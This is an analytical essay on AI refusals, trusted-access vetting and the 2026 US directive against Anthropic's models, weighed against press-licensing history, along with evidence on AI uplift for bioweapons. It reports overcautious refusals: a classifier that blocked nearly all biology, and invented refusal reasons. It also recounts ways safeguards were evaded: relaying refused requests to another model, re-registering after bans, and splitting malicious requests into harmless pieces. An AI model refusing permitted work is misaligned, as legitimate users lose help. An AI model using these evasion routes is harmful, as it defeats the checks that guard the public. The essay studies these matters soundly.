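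DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases open-weight models, so it has much less control over them. It can train a model to refuse, but it can't keep a separate classifier between the model and someone who runs it on their own computer. Users can also modify the model to remove its refusals. Constantinides and Quick didn't need to do this because, in their experience, open-weight models consistently answered biology questions without modification. How DeepSeek's model answers a question about cleaning up patient samples is a poor guide to how it would respond to a request for help with a weapon.

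### Trusted access as a licence for the user

A vaccine technician and a terrorist could type the same words, so no classifier that uses only the text can reliably tell them apart. With trusted access, the developer tries to solve this by vetting each customer once and then applying looser rules to that customer's requests. If the vetting works, dangerous requests should be rarer among approved customers than among the public, so a looser classifier should let fewer of them through than it would if applied to the public.

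Trusted access licenses particular readers, whereas England licensed books, which anyone could then read. The American biosecurity board wanted something similar to trusted access for the bird flu papers in 2011 but could not find a workable way to do it. AI companies have an easier job because their customers already have accounts, and a company can loosen the restrictions on one account without publishing anything.

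Anthropic's plans for biologists became more cautious over the summer. In June it planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, instead applies safeguards designed for professional research to approved users and leaves all other safeguards in place. The program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

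In September the programme admitted only US organisations, and Research & Development World described it as invitation-only. By November Anthropic had expanded it and was inviting applications from life-science researchers. Mythos users must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, so the company can still go back and look for misuse after approving them.

According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can apply to use its main models for biology, but those that need its most capable biology models must ask about GPT-Rosalind instead. Applicants must prove their identity and their connection to the organisation, and show that the research fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work, genomics and supervised scientific education.

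The organisation also has to monitor its own staff. OpenAI's terms call for channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety or security.

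These terms combine licensing with a private form of after-the-fact liability. If someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms and OpenAI has to pay a third party as a result, the customer must reimburse OpenAI. Government bodies that can't legally agree to this are exempt. The clause gives a university or company a financial reason to supervise its researchers, but a small firm might not be able to pay for a disaster.

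Large institutions with compliance departments can meet these conditions most easily. A two-person start-up may have nobody to put in charge of insider threats, and an independent researcher has no institution to vouch for them. A student can qualify for OpenAI's programme only through an organisation that supervises the work. Foreign laboratories could not get Mythos 5.1 at launch, however good their safety record. The English decree of 1637 allowed only twenty master printers, which protected them from competition. Approved laboratories may gain a similar advantage over competitors who are just as trustworthy but harder to check.

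## Is an AI model's refusal a prior restraint?

Under American law only the government can impose a prior restraint, so a company's refusal to answer a question is not one. But refusals share several of the faults that critics found in licensing. Since June 2026 the US government has influenced what at least one developer's models refuse, and it has approved the release of individual models.

### Judging a refusal by the checklist

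The American press and film cases suggested questions to ask about any restraint. Anthropic's biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, which sends blocked requests to a weaker model, is a good test case because the company has described it in some detail.

A refusal can come earlier than a licenser's decision. L'Estrange had a finished manuscript to read, whereas a classifier can block a request before the model has written anything. The classifier also takes almost no time, so users avoid the months-long wait that Maryland's film distributors faced. But Anthropic took two months to narrow its original biology block, and researchers who want looser rules have to wait for vetting.

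Emerson's complaint that a licenser must inspect everything applies fully to the classifier, which checks every request and misses far less than the English licensers did. It blocks requests in only a few technical fields, but in June 2026 one of those fields covered nearly all of biology.

*Freedman v. Maryland* put the burden of proof on the censor. Anthropic in effect puts it on the user, because it deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are very likely harmless. The user's only way to offer evidence in reply is to apply for trusted access.

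An AI company has better incentives than a film censor. A censor lost nothing by banning a good film, but an AI company that refuses too much annoys customers who can go to a competitor. That probably helps explain why Anthropic narrowed the block in August. But a company still has much more to lose from one catastrophic answer than from any single refusal.

Users usually learn that something has happened, but not always what or why. SpeechMap, a project that measures what AI models will and won't help people say, complains in the July 2026 essay *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* that Anthropic's consumer app shows a vague pop-up that doesn't identify what triggered the block. In some cases the only sign of a switch to the weaker model is a changed label. SpeechMap thinks programmers who use the model directly get much better notice.

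When a model does explain a refusal, the explanation may be wrong. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from five companies for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about countries that don't. Some refusals had no explanation. Others cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same model would then write a flyer attacking Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board used a small number of prompts and could not tell what caused the difference. An invented reason is arguably worse than none, since the user may waste time trying to satisfy a rule that doesn't exist.

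Fable's users can reword a request, complain to Anthropic or apply for vetting, but nobody outside the company can overturn a refusal. Even if an outsider could, few people would appeal over one answer. Film distributors likewise seldom appealed over a single film, which let censors' weak decisions become final.

Refusals also happen in private, so other users don't hear about them. SpeechMap calls on developers to publish refusal statistics by topic and model version. Even without those statistics, outsiders can learn a good deal by sending a model thousands of test prompts, as SpeechMap does. Nobody in Restoration London could have tested L'Estrange's licensing decisions on that scale.

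A refusal is therefore faster than licensing and easier for outsiders to study, but it does worse on the burden of proof, reasons and appeals. These faults would matter more if the company had a licenser's power.

### What a company can't do

When L'Estrange refused a licence, no printer in England could lawfully print the book. Anthropic is in roughly the position of a printer who turns down a job, because a user whose request it refuses can still ask a different company's model, look the answer up, or write the text without help. The alternative may be better than the model Anthropic offers in Fable's place, as Constantinides and Quick found with their diagnostic question.

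SpeechMap acknowledges that people can still write for themselves, but predicts that this will matter less each year as AI becomes the tool most people use to write. A refusal would then make its topic harder to write about. SpeechMap compares this to press licensing, which controlled the printing press but never stopped anyone from talking. Locke similarly argued that a man should be free to print whatever he was free to say.

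The burden on legitimate users depends on how many developers refuse the same requests. A virologist loses some time and perhaps some quality if one company blocks virology, but much more if every strong model blocks it.

The writing argument also fits some refusals better than others. It applies to an essayist who wants help with an article about pandemics, but a vaccine technician who asks how to grow flu virus wants to learn something, not write. Refusing the technician is more like a librarian keeping a book behind the desk, so the rights of readers matter here at least as much as the rights of writers.

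### A developer's right to choose

A company may also have a constitutional right to refuse. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that selecting training data and setting guardrails are editorial choices, like a newspaper's choice of what to print. The argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which dealt with two state laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. A majority of the US Supreme Court described a platform's selection of posts as protected expression, though Barthold admits that the Court did not strictly need this point to decide the case. On this view, a law that forced Anthropic to answer virology questions would interfere with the company's own speech.

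Critics reply that nobody at the company chooses the words of a particular answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had been talking to a chatbot. The judge refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, saying the defendants had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. The case later settled. Barthold answers with a 1995 decision that protected the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade even though they let in almost anyone who wanted to march.

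The objection is weaker against refusals, whoever is right about answers. People at Anthropic wrote the rules for the biology classifier and chose how cautious to make it, so a refusal reflects a deliberate human decision more clearly than most of what the model writes.

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, goes further and treats the model itself as speech, because it encodes a body of text that people selected. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein disagree because no human writes or can read a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Paradis replies that nobody can read the etchings on a CD either. But Paradis thinks there is legal support for banning AI systems from giving instructions for making illegal drugs, so the two sides are closer on dangerous instructions than on models in general.

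The reader's rights are less settled. Barthold cites several cases in which the Supreme Court protected a right to receive information, including a 1965 decision that the post office could not make people ask specially for communist propaganda from China. But a person wrote that propaganda, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) considers it an open question whether the First Amendment protects people who want to read something from an AI. Sunstein adds that speech the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as criminal solicitation, remains unprotected when it comes from a machine.

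A constitutional right to receive information would be a right against the government, so it would not give the technician a claim against Anthropic. In practice, the developer's rights and the reader's rights both imply that a company may refuse for its own reasons, but that the government needs a good justification for making it refuse.

### Restraint through private companies

Governments can exploit that difference by getting a company to do the blocking. According to SpeechMap, the legal scholar Jack Balkin calls this "digital prior restraint". Officials press the private firms that carry speech to monitor and block it, and the firms then act as licensers without giving notice or reasons. Balkin's account is about platforms that remove what somebody has already written. SpeechMap argues that refusals extend the pattern to an earlier stage, because a blocked post has at least been drafted,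 whereas a text that a model refuses to help write may never exist.

American courts sometimes treat such pressure as censorship. A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was an unconstitutional system of informal prior restraint. But plaintiffs have to show that the pressure caused the harm they complain of. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court threw out a case about officials' pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown this.

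The Stationers' Company is an older example of a private body enforcing public rules. It searched printers' premises for the government and got a protected market in return. An AI company makes a similar bargain when it tightens its classifier to satisfy officials so that it can keep selling its model.

The comparison is limited because the Stationers had a legal monopoly and could search a rival's shop, while Anthropic has no such monopoly and can police only its own product. But the English system was more accountable in one respect, because the Licensing Act was a published statute that Parliament had to keep renewing, while the American arrangement of 2026 began with a letter that the government has not published.

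### The US government's intervention in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and gave a limited group of companies access so they could fix their software. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* reports that when Anthropic wanted to let more companies in, the White House said no and Anthropic complied. Its author, Zvi Mowshowitz, thought formal review of the most powerful models could be right, but expected informal decisions to favour well-connected companies.

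President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Within 60 days, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

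- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

A draft from May allowed a longer period of access, up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Under the signed order, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

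Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department directed it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationalities, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute.

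The government's side comes mostly from officials speaking to reporters. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, reports that an official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. If that is accurate, the jailbreak was only part of the reason, and the government also wanted time to prepare for what the model could do.

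The legal basis is uncertain because the directive is secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the basis was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters about selling chips to China, but never one this broad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

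Anthropic and the government then negotiated in private. More than a hundred security executives signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted, arguing that finding and fixing bugs is routine defensive work. On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added new cybersecurity safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. SpeechMap quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

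OpenAI had meanwhile accepted limits on its next release. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, it said that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request, but that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government was approving each customer, with about 20 partners at launch. The administration cleared the model for broad release on 8 July, according to a later Axios report.

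### Who decided what Fable refuses?

After the talks, outsiders could no longer tell which of Fable's safeguards were Anthropic's own choice. SpeechMap argues that Anthropic can't realistically loosen the new cybersecurity filters, because it has just seen what happens when the government finds a safeguard inadequate. The biology filters are harder to interpret. The government tested all of Fable's safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether it made no demands about biology, found the existing filters strict enough, or made demands that Anthropic already met.

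In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology block, so the talks had evidently not stopped it from changing that filter. This doesn't show whether Anthropic asked Commerce first.

SpeechMap also tested the model after its return and found that its behaviour had changed on only a small fraction of prompts. SpeechMap thinks the filters' new legal position matters more than their content, which is a reasonable warning about the future. But the effect on discussion for users in July was small, and SpeechMap says that nobody was trying to restrict speech. A court would find it hard to apply *Bantam Books* to officials who were worried about computer code and a company that already had its own filters.

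### Licensing in practice

The administration denies that it has created a licensing system, and the executive order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that officials describe the framework as voluntary and say it balances American leadership in AI with cybersecurity concerns.

Analysts who call it licensing base that view on what happened to the companies. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do. The government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to a request, but it did so two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models off the market.

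The framework's design adds to the pressure. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* notes that because the test is classified, a developer can find out whether a model is covered only by taking part. A say in choosing early customers is also commercially valuable. Reddy considers whether developers might make the framework irrelevant by ignoring it, but thinks the treatment of Anthropic makes that unlikely. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a similar point in a more favorable way, saying that the order rejects a mandatory regulator but builds the measuring system that one would need.

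Agencies had until the start of August to design the voluntary framework, and Commerce wrote to Anthropic ten days into that period. Some accounts say that the government ignored the voluntary process in June, and others that it used it, but neither is quite right. The directive shows what the government will do without an agreed procedure, but it is weaker evidence of how officials will behave once they have one.

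The directive came after Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so it was also not a licence in the usual sense. It was closer to the Minnesota order against the *Saturday Press*, which stopped all later issues after nine had been published. The release of GPT-5.6 was closer to licensing, because the government approved the early customers before the launch and the wider release afterwards.

The Center for American Progress writes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and that several senators have written to ask for details. The think tank accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts, and perhaps to give itself the power to override a restriction. It warns that under secret rules the government could give one political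 party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

### Would a licensing law survive in court?

Mark and Scher examined this question in September 2025, before any of these events. They favour restrictions on dangerous models and wanted to know how Congress could write a law that judges would uphold. They considered a licensing system for releasing models and a classification system for AI research, and thought licensing was more likely to be upheld.

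The answer depends largely on whether the First Amendment applies. Mark and Scher expect it to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, because weights instruct a machine and convey nothing to a human reader. Paradis takes the opposite view of the weights. Mark and Scher also disagree with Barthold about readers' rights. They don't think a sound, such as a tree falling, becomes speech just because someone hears it. They do expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model's help as that person's own speech.

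If the First Amendment does apply, Mark and Scher would treat a licensing system as an administrative prior restraint, which courts allow if it has four safeguards. The June directive did badly by that standard.

| Safeguard | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear standards for approval or refusal | Commerce published no standard, and Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details |
| A prompt decision | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days |
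| Review by a court | Anthropic and the government settled the matter in private talks |
| The government must justify a refusal | Anthropic added new safeguards before getting its models back |

A system that ignores what a model says might not need these safeguards, because courts are more lenient towards "content-neutral" rules, which regulate how people speak rather than what they say. But a biology safety test has to examine the content of a model's answers. Mark and Scher therefore advise planning for strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than necessary.

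The argument that a ban on releasing models that help make biological weapons could be constitutional relies mainly on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching two listed terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. The precedent supports acting on a future danger, but it covered help to groups the government had named. A rule about releasing a model would affect everyone who wants to use it, so a judge might well look more closely at how much harmless speech it stops.

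Classifying AI research would be harder to defend. Mark and Scher call it a classic prior restraint, so it would have to pass Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. They found only one case, about the hydrogen bomb, in which a court directly addressed research that is secret from the moment it is created. Judge Warren knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The Center for American Progress now refers to numerous incidents of models hacking without permission. Those incidents strengthen the general case for regulation, but they show little about how much damage publishing a particular research paper would do.

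Agencies may also lack the legal authority to license AI models. Courts now expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher found no agency with clear power to license AI models and concluded that Congress would have to pass a new law. They did not discuss export controls, but the same reasoning raises doubts about Commerce's action in June. A judge could fairly ask whether Congress meant an export law to let Commerce take a product away from American customers.

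New rules would also take a long time. For an important rule, White House review can last up to 90 days, followed by 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 more days of review. Together these steps could take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule, and developers release new models faster than that. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this procedure. Congress could do so and still give developers a deadline and a court hearing whenever the regulator refuses a particular model, because the *Freedman* safeguards concern individual decisions, not how agencies write rules.

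The closest precedent for the June directive is Daniel Bernstein's challenge to export licences for encryption software, which ended without a final ruling because the government relaxed its rules. The Commerce Department likewise lifted the controls on Fable 5 within three weeks, which left little for a court to decide.

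## How much do AI answers add to biological danger, and can misuse be caught afterwards?

Judge Warren blocked the hydrogen bomb article without estimating how likely it was to lead to a disaster. Researchers studying AI and biology have tried to be more exact by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with other available sources. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, traces the question to a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. A list of names is far from enough to make a weapon, and later studies have tested how much more help a model can give.

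### Novices in a laboratory

The strongest evidence about practical work comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use, without safety classifiers, the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3.

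Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using the kind of virus that carries genes in gene therapy. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The main measure was completion of the three central tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved.

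The trial had only nine successes, so its result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it 2.6-fold. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group did better on smaller measures. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

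Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA pieces and materials to use, and a beginner may not know enough to spot the errors. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Participants in the trial didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the separate tasks into one project, which are some of an attacker's hardest problems. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks and might learn to use the models better. Even with everything supplied, fewer than one person in sixteen finished, which suggests hands-on skill was a bigger obstacle than missing information.

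According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They also thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That is only a forecast, but it is a reason not to assume that deaths would rise by the same factor as laboratory success.

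### Novices at a computer

AI made a much larger difference to work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 with technical backgrounds and programming skills typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

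Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken using the internet but no AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were getting less out of the models than they could have. This study also left the models' safeguards in place, and about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dual-use potential. Developers have strengthened their safeguards since then.

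The study was small, and participants knew whether they were supposed to use AI. Some had experience testing models, which most novices lack, and a few found some of the questions posted online. These problems make the exact figure of 4.16 doubtful, but the gap is so large that they probably don't fully explain it.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one study counted correct answers and the other counted people who could make an experiment work themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the same distinction and adds that uplift depends on what the user already knows. An expert in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps, while a specialist is more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than any new basic ability.

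### Newer models and more expert users

Both studies tested models from mid-2025. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4 several times, most recently with Opus 5.5, and now also sells the stronger Fable models. The laboratory trial's models were already out of date when its results came out in February 2026. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), points out that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles.

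Later tests of models working alone suggest that the on-screen advantage has held up or grown. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compared AI agents with PhD biologists who had coding experience. The agents consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but results were more mixed on tasks that needed biological creativity. The test covered only some of the steps a real project would need, all of them on a computer.

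Experts may matter more than novices, because they already have the laboratory skills that most of Active Site's participants lacked. The evidence about them comes mainly from developers. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, the Mythos Preview model tended to overcomplicate plans and was bad at telling workable ideas from unworkable ones. Its successor, Mythos 5, may be more useful. jc-aiwiki's summary of the Mythos 5 system card reports that teams of general biologists using the model outperformed teams of specialists in one tabletop study, which tested planning rather than laboratory work.

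Anthropic's judgement has changed quickly. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce new kinds of biological or chemical weapon. It rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from new ones low but very uncertain. In June, Anthropic still placed Mythos 5 below its threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

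The most powerful models are no longer the only ones to reach the lower threshold, which covers help with known weapons. In July Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having reached it, though Fable 5 was the more capable model overall. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built for speed, as "High" in biological and chemical capability. TokenFeed reports that it was the first model in the Instant series to receive that rating.

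These ratings describe how much a model could help someone who got past its safeguards. They don't measure how many people want to try, or how many of those would succeed.

The latest assessment, of Mythos 5.1 in September, again put the model over the lower threshold and under the higher one. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, objected that the conclusion depended mostly on experts finding the model's advice inadequate, and that fewer than ten experts may have been involved. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually generous or harsh expert could change the result.

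Anthropic also has mixed incentives when it rates the danger of its own models. A low rating makes a model easier to sell widely, while a high one makes it look powerful.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than a hundred national security experts. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measures expert opinion and can't replace a laboratory trial with current models.

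### The September 2026 misuse report

Trials measure what people could do with a model, but developers can also examine what their customers actually do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes the most notable misuse the company had found over eight months. Its biology chapter covers five cases, all involving "working scientists". Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them in danger.

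| Research | Help from Claude | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread | Editing of research write-ups | Blocked requests for help with a grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Mostly clerical help with data and study planning | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | Allowed it, since the work focused on weakening the virus |
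| Venom compounds, mainly as possible medicines | Building a catalogue and a design tool | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Computer design work and progress reports | Allowed most of it |

None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, which is consistent with the strict biology block having worked. But Fable 5 went on sale only in June, so it was available for a small part of the period. The report also can describe only misuse that the company noticed.

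Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts, "most of them ordinary civilian science", though some had notable dual-use potential. It didn't say how many. The company took its cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely get around its access controls, not that biological threats "currently uplifted by Claude" are imminent.

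Some press coverage went further than Anthropic did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic never claimed. Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, described "several potential plots", but also quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying the company didn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". The word "blocked" is also misleading for the last three cases in the table, where the classifier let most or all of the work through. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* used the same word in its headline, but explained that the company alleged no intent to cause harm.

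The five cases show that people who already have laboratories want to use the best models and will go to some trouble to get access to them. Because the cases involve trained scientists, they don't show whether Claude could turn a novice into a threat.

### What the bans achieved

The chikungunya case is the best test of banning people after the fact. In May 2026 the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and Anthropic's staff looked further because the work was meant for a military research institute. They found that such a request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised its users' locations, and its developer had built a feature that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

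Anthropic banned every associated account, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the authorities and other AI companies what it had found. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. At that point the scientists were still reaching Claude through other companies' services. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups.

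In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs reports Anthropic's statement that it disrupted every operation it described, though "disrupted" evidently can mean interrupted for a few days.

Something similar happened on a larger scale outside biology. Anthropic accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. An AI account is much easier to replace than a seventeenth-century printing press, so losing one is a weak penalty for anyone with the money and skill to open another.

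A ban also can't take back help the model has already given. The smallpox-related grant application took about an hour to write, and whoever asked for it could keep it. In a case involving conventional weapons, Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that no longer depended on the model.

Investigators who reviewed accounts afterwards found things that screening each request had missed. A classifier mainly assesses the text in front of it, while an investigator can consider months of activity, the institution behind the work and how the user connected. For example, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying software, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small, harmless-looking pieces whose purpose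 was visible only when someone looked at them together.

This kind of review depends on records. The chikungunya platform used a service that kept no data, which hid the content of its users' conversations. The review also depends on someone acting on what the records show. This became an issue after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, because OpenAI had already flagged the attacker's account.

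### Why the requests didn't reveal intent

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the company still couldn't say what the work was for. The findings, like those in the 2011 bird flu papers, could help scientists spot a dangerous strain or help someone make one.

Anthropic argues that a user who openly states a wish to do harm is usually unsophisticated, because a capable one would hide it. Scientists in a weapons programme may also not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of people to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Questions from scientists who believed this would have been unlikely to reveal the programme's purpose.

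Some of the facts that worried Anthropic came from outside the science. The chikungunya work involved a military institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the materials' identity vague in progress reports. Neither fact proves misuse, since military laboratories also develop vaccines and scientists have ordinary reasons for secrecy.

Anthropic could ban users without proving intent. In the venom and toxin cases, it said it banned the users for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. Restoration officials may have used a missing licence in much the same way. A location rule is much easier to enforce than a rule about purpose, but it shuts out cancer researchers as well as weapons scientists in countries where Claude isn't allowed.

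### Vetted access and the sceptics

Anthropic concluded that "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" when it can't reliably identify a user's intent. The company therefore considers trusted access the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Trusted access would combine information about the user and their institution with stored records that staff could check for misuse. Classifiers would still guard the most dangerous material. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, also told Volz that only trusted researchers should have these tools.

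The cases support part of this conclusion. In the bird flu case, blocking in advance seems to have achieved more than the bans did elsewhere, because it left the researcher with models that Anthropic thinks gave only limited help. The venom and toxin cases show why a classifier alone is not enough, because a filter strict enough to stop that work would also have stopped the search for new painkillers.

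But "the only safe way" is an overstatement. When Claude would refuse a request, the chikungunya platform sent it to a more permissive model, and vetting Anthropic's customers would not stop those requests. Vetting can withhold only the advantage that Claude has over the best model an unvetted scientist can get elsewhere, and that advantage can shrink within months. Vetting also has to detect false identities, which the platform's operator easily created.

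Outsiders can hardly check any of this. Combs quotes a user of the social network X who complained that Anthropic had made more claims "that cannot be verified" and that the media had repeated them uncritically. The complaint is partly fair. Anthropic had reasons to withhold the names and institutions, but without them nobody else can test its reading of the cases. The report also supports policies the company already had, including its limits on where people can use Claude and its vetting scheme.

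Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were the two outside experts who reviewed the report before it came out. Monarez thought the findings supported existing fears about covert use of AI. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, a stronger claim than Anthropic was willing to make. Reading a finished report is also a much weaker check than examining the conversations it was based on.

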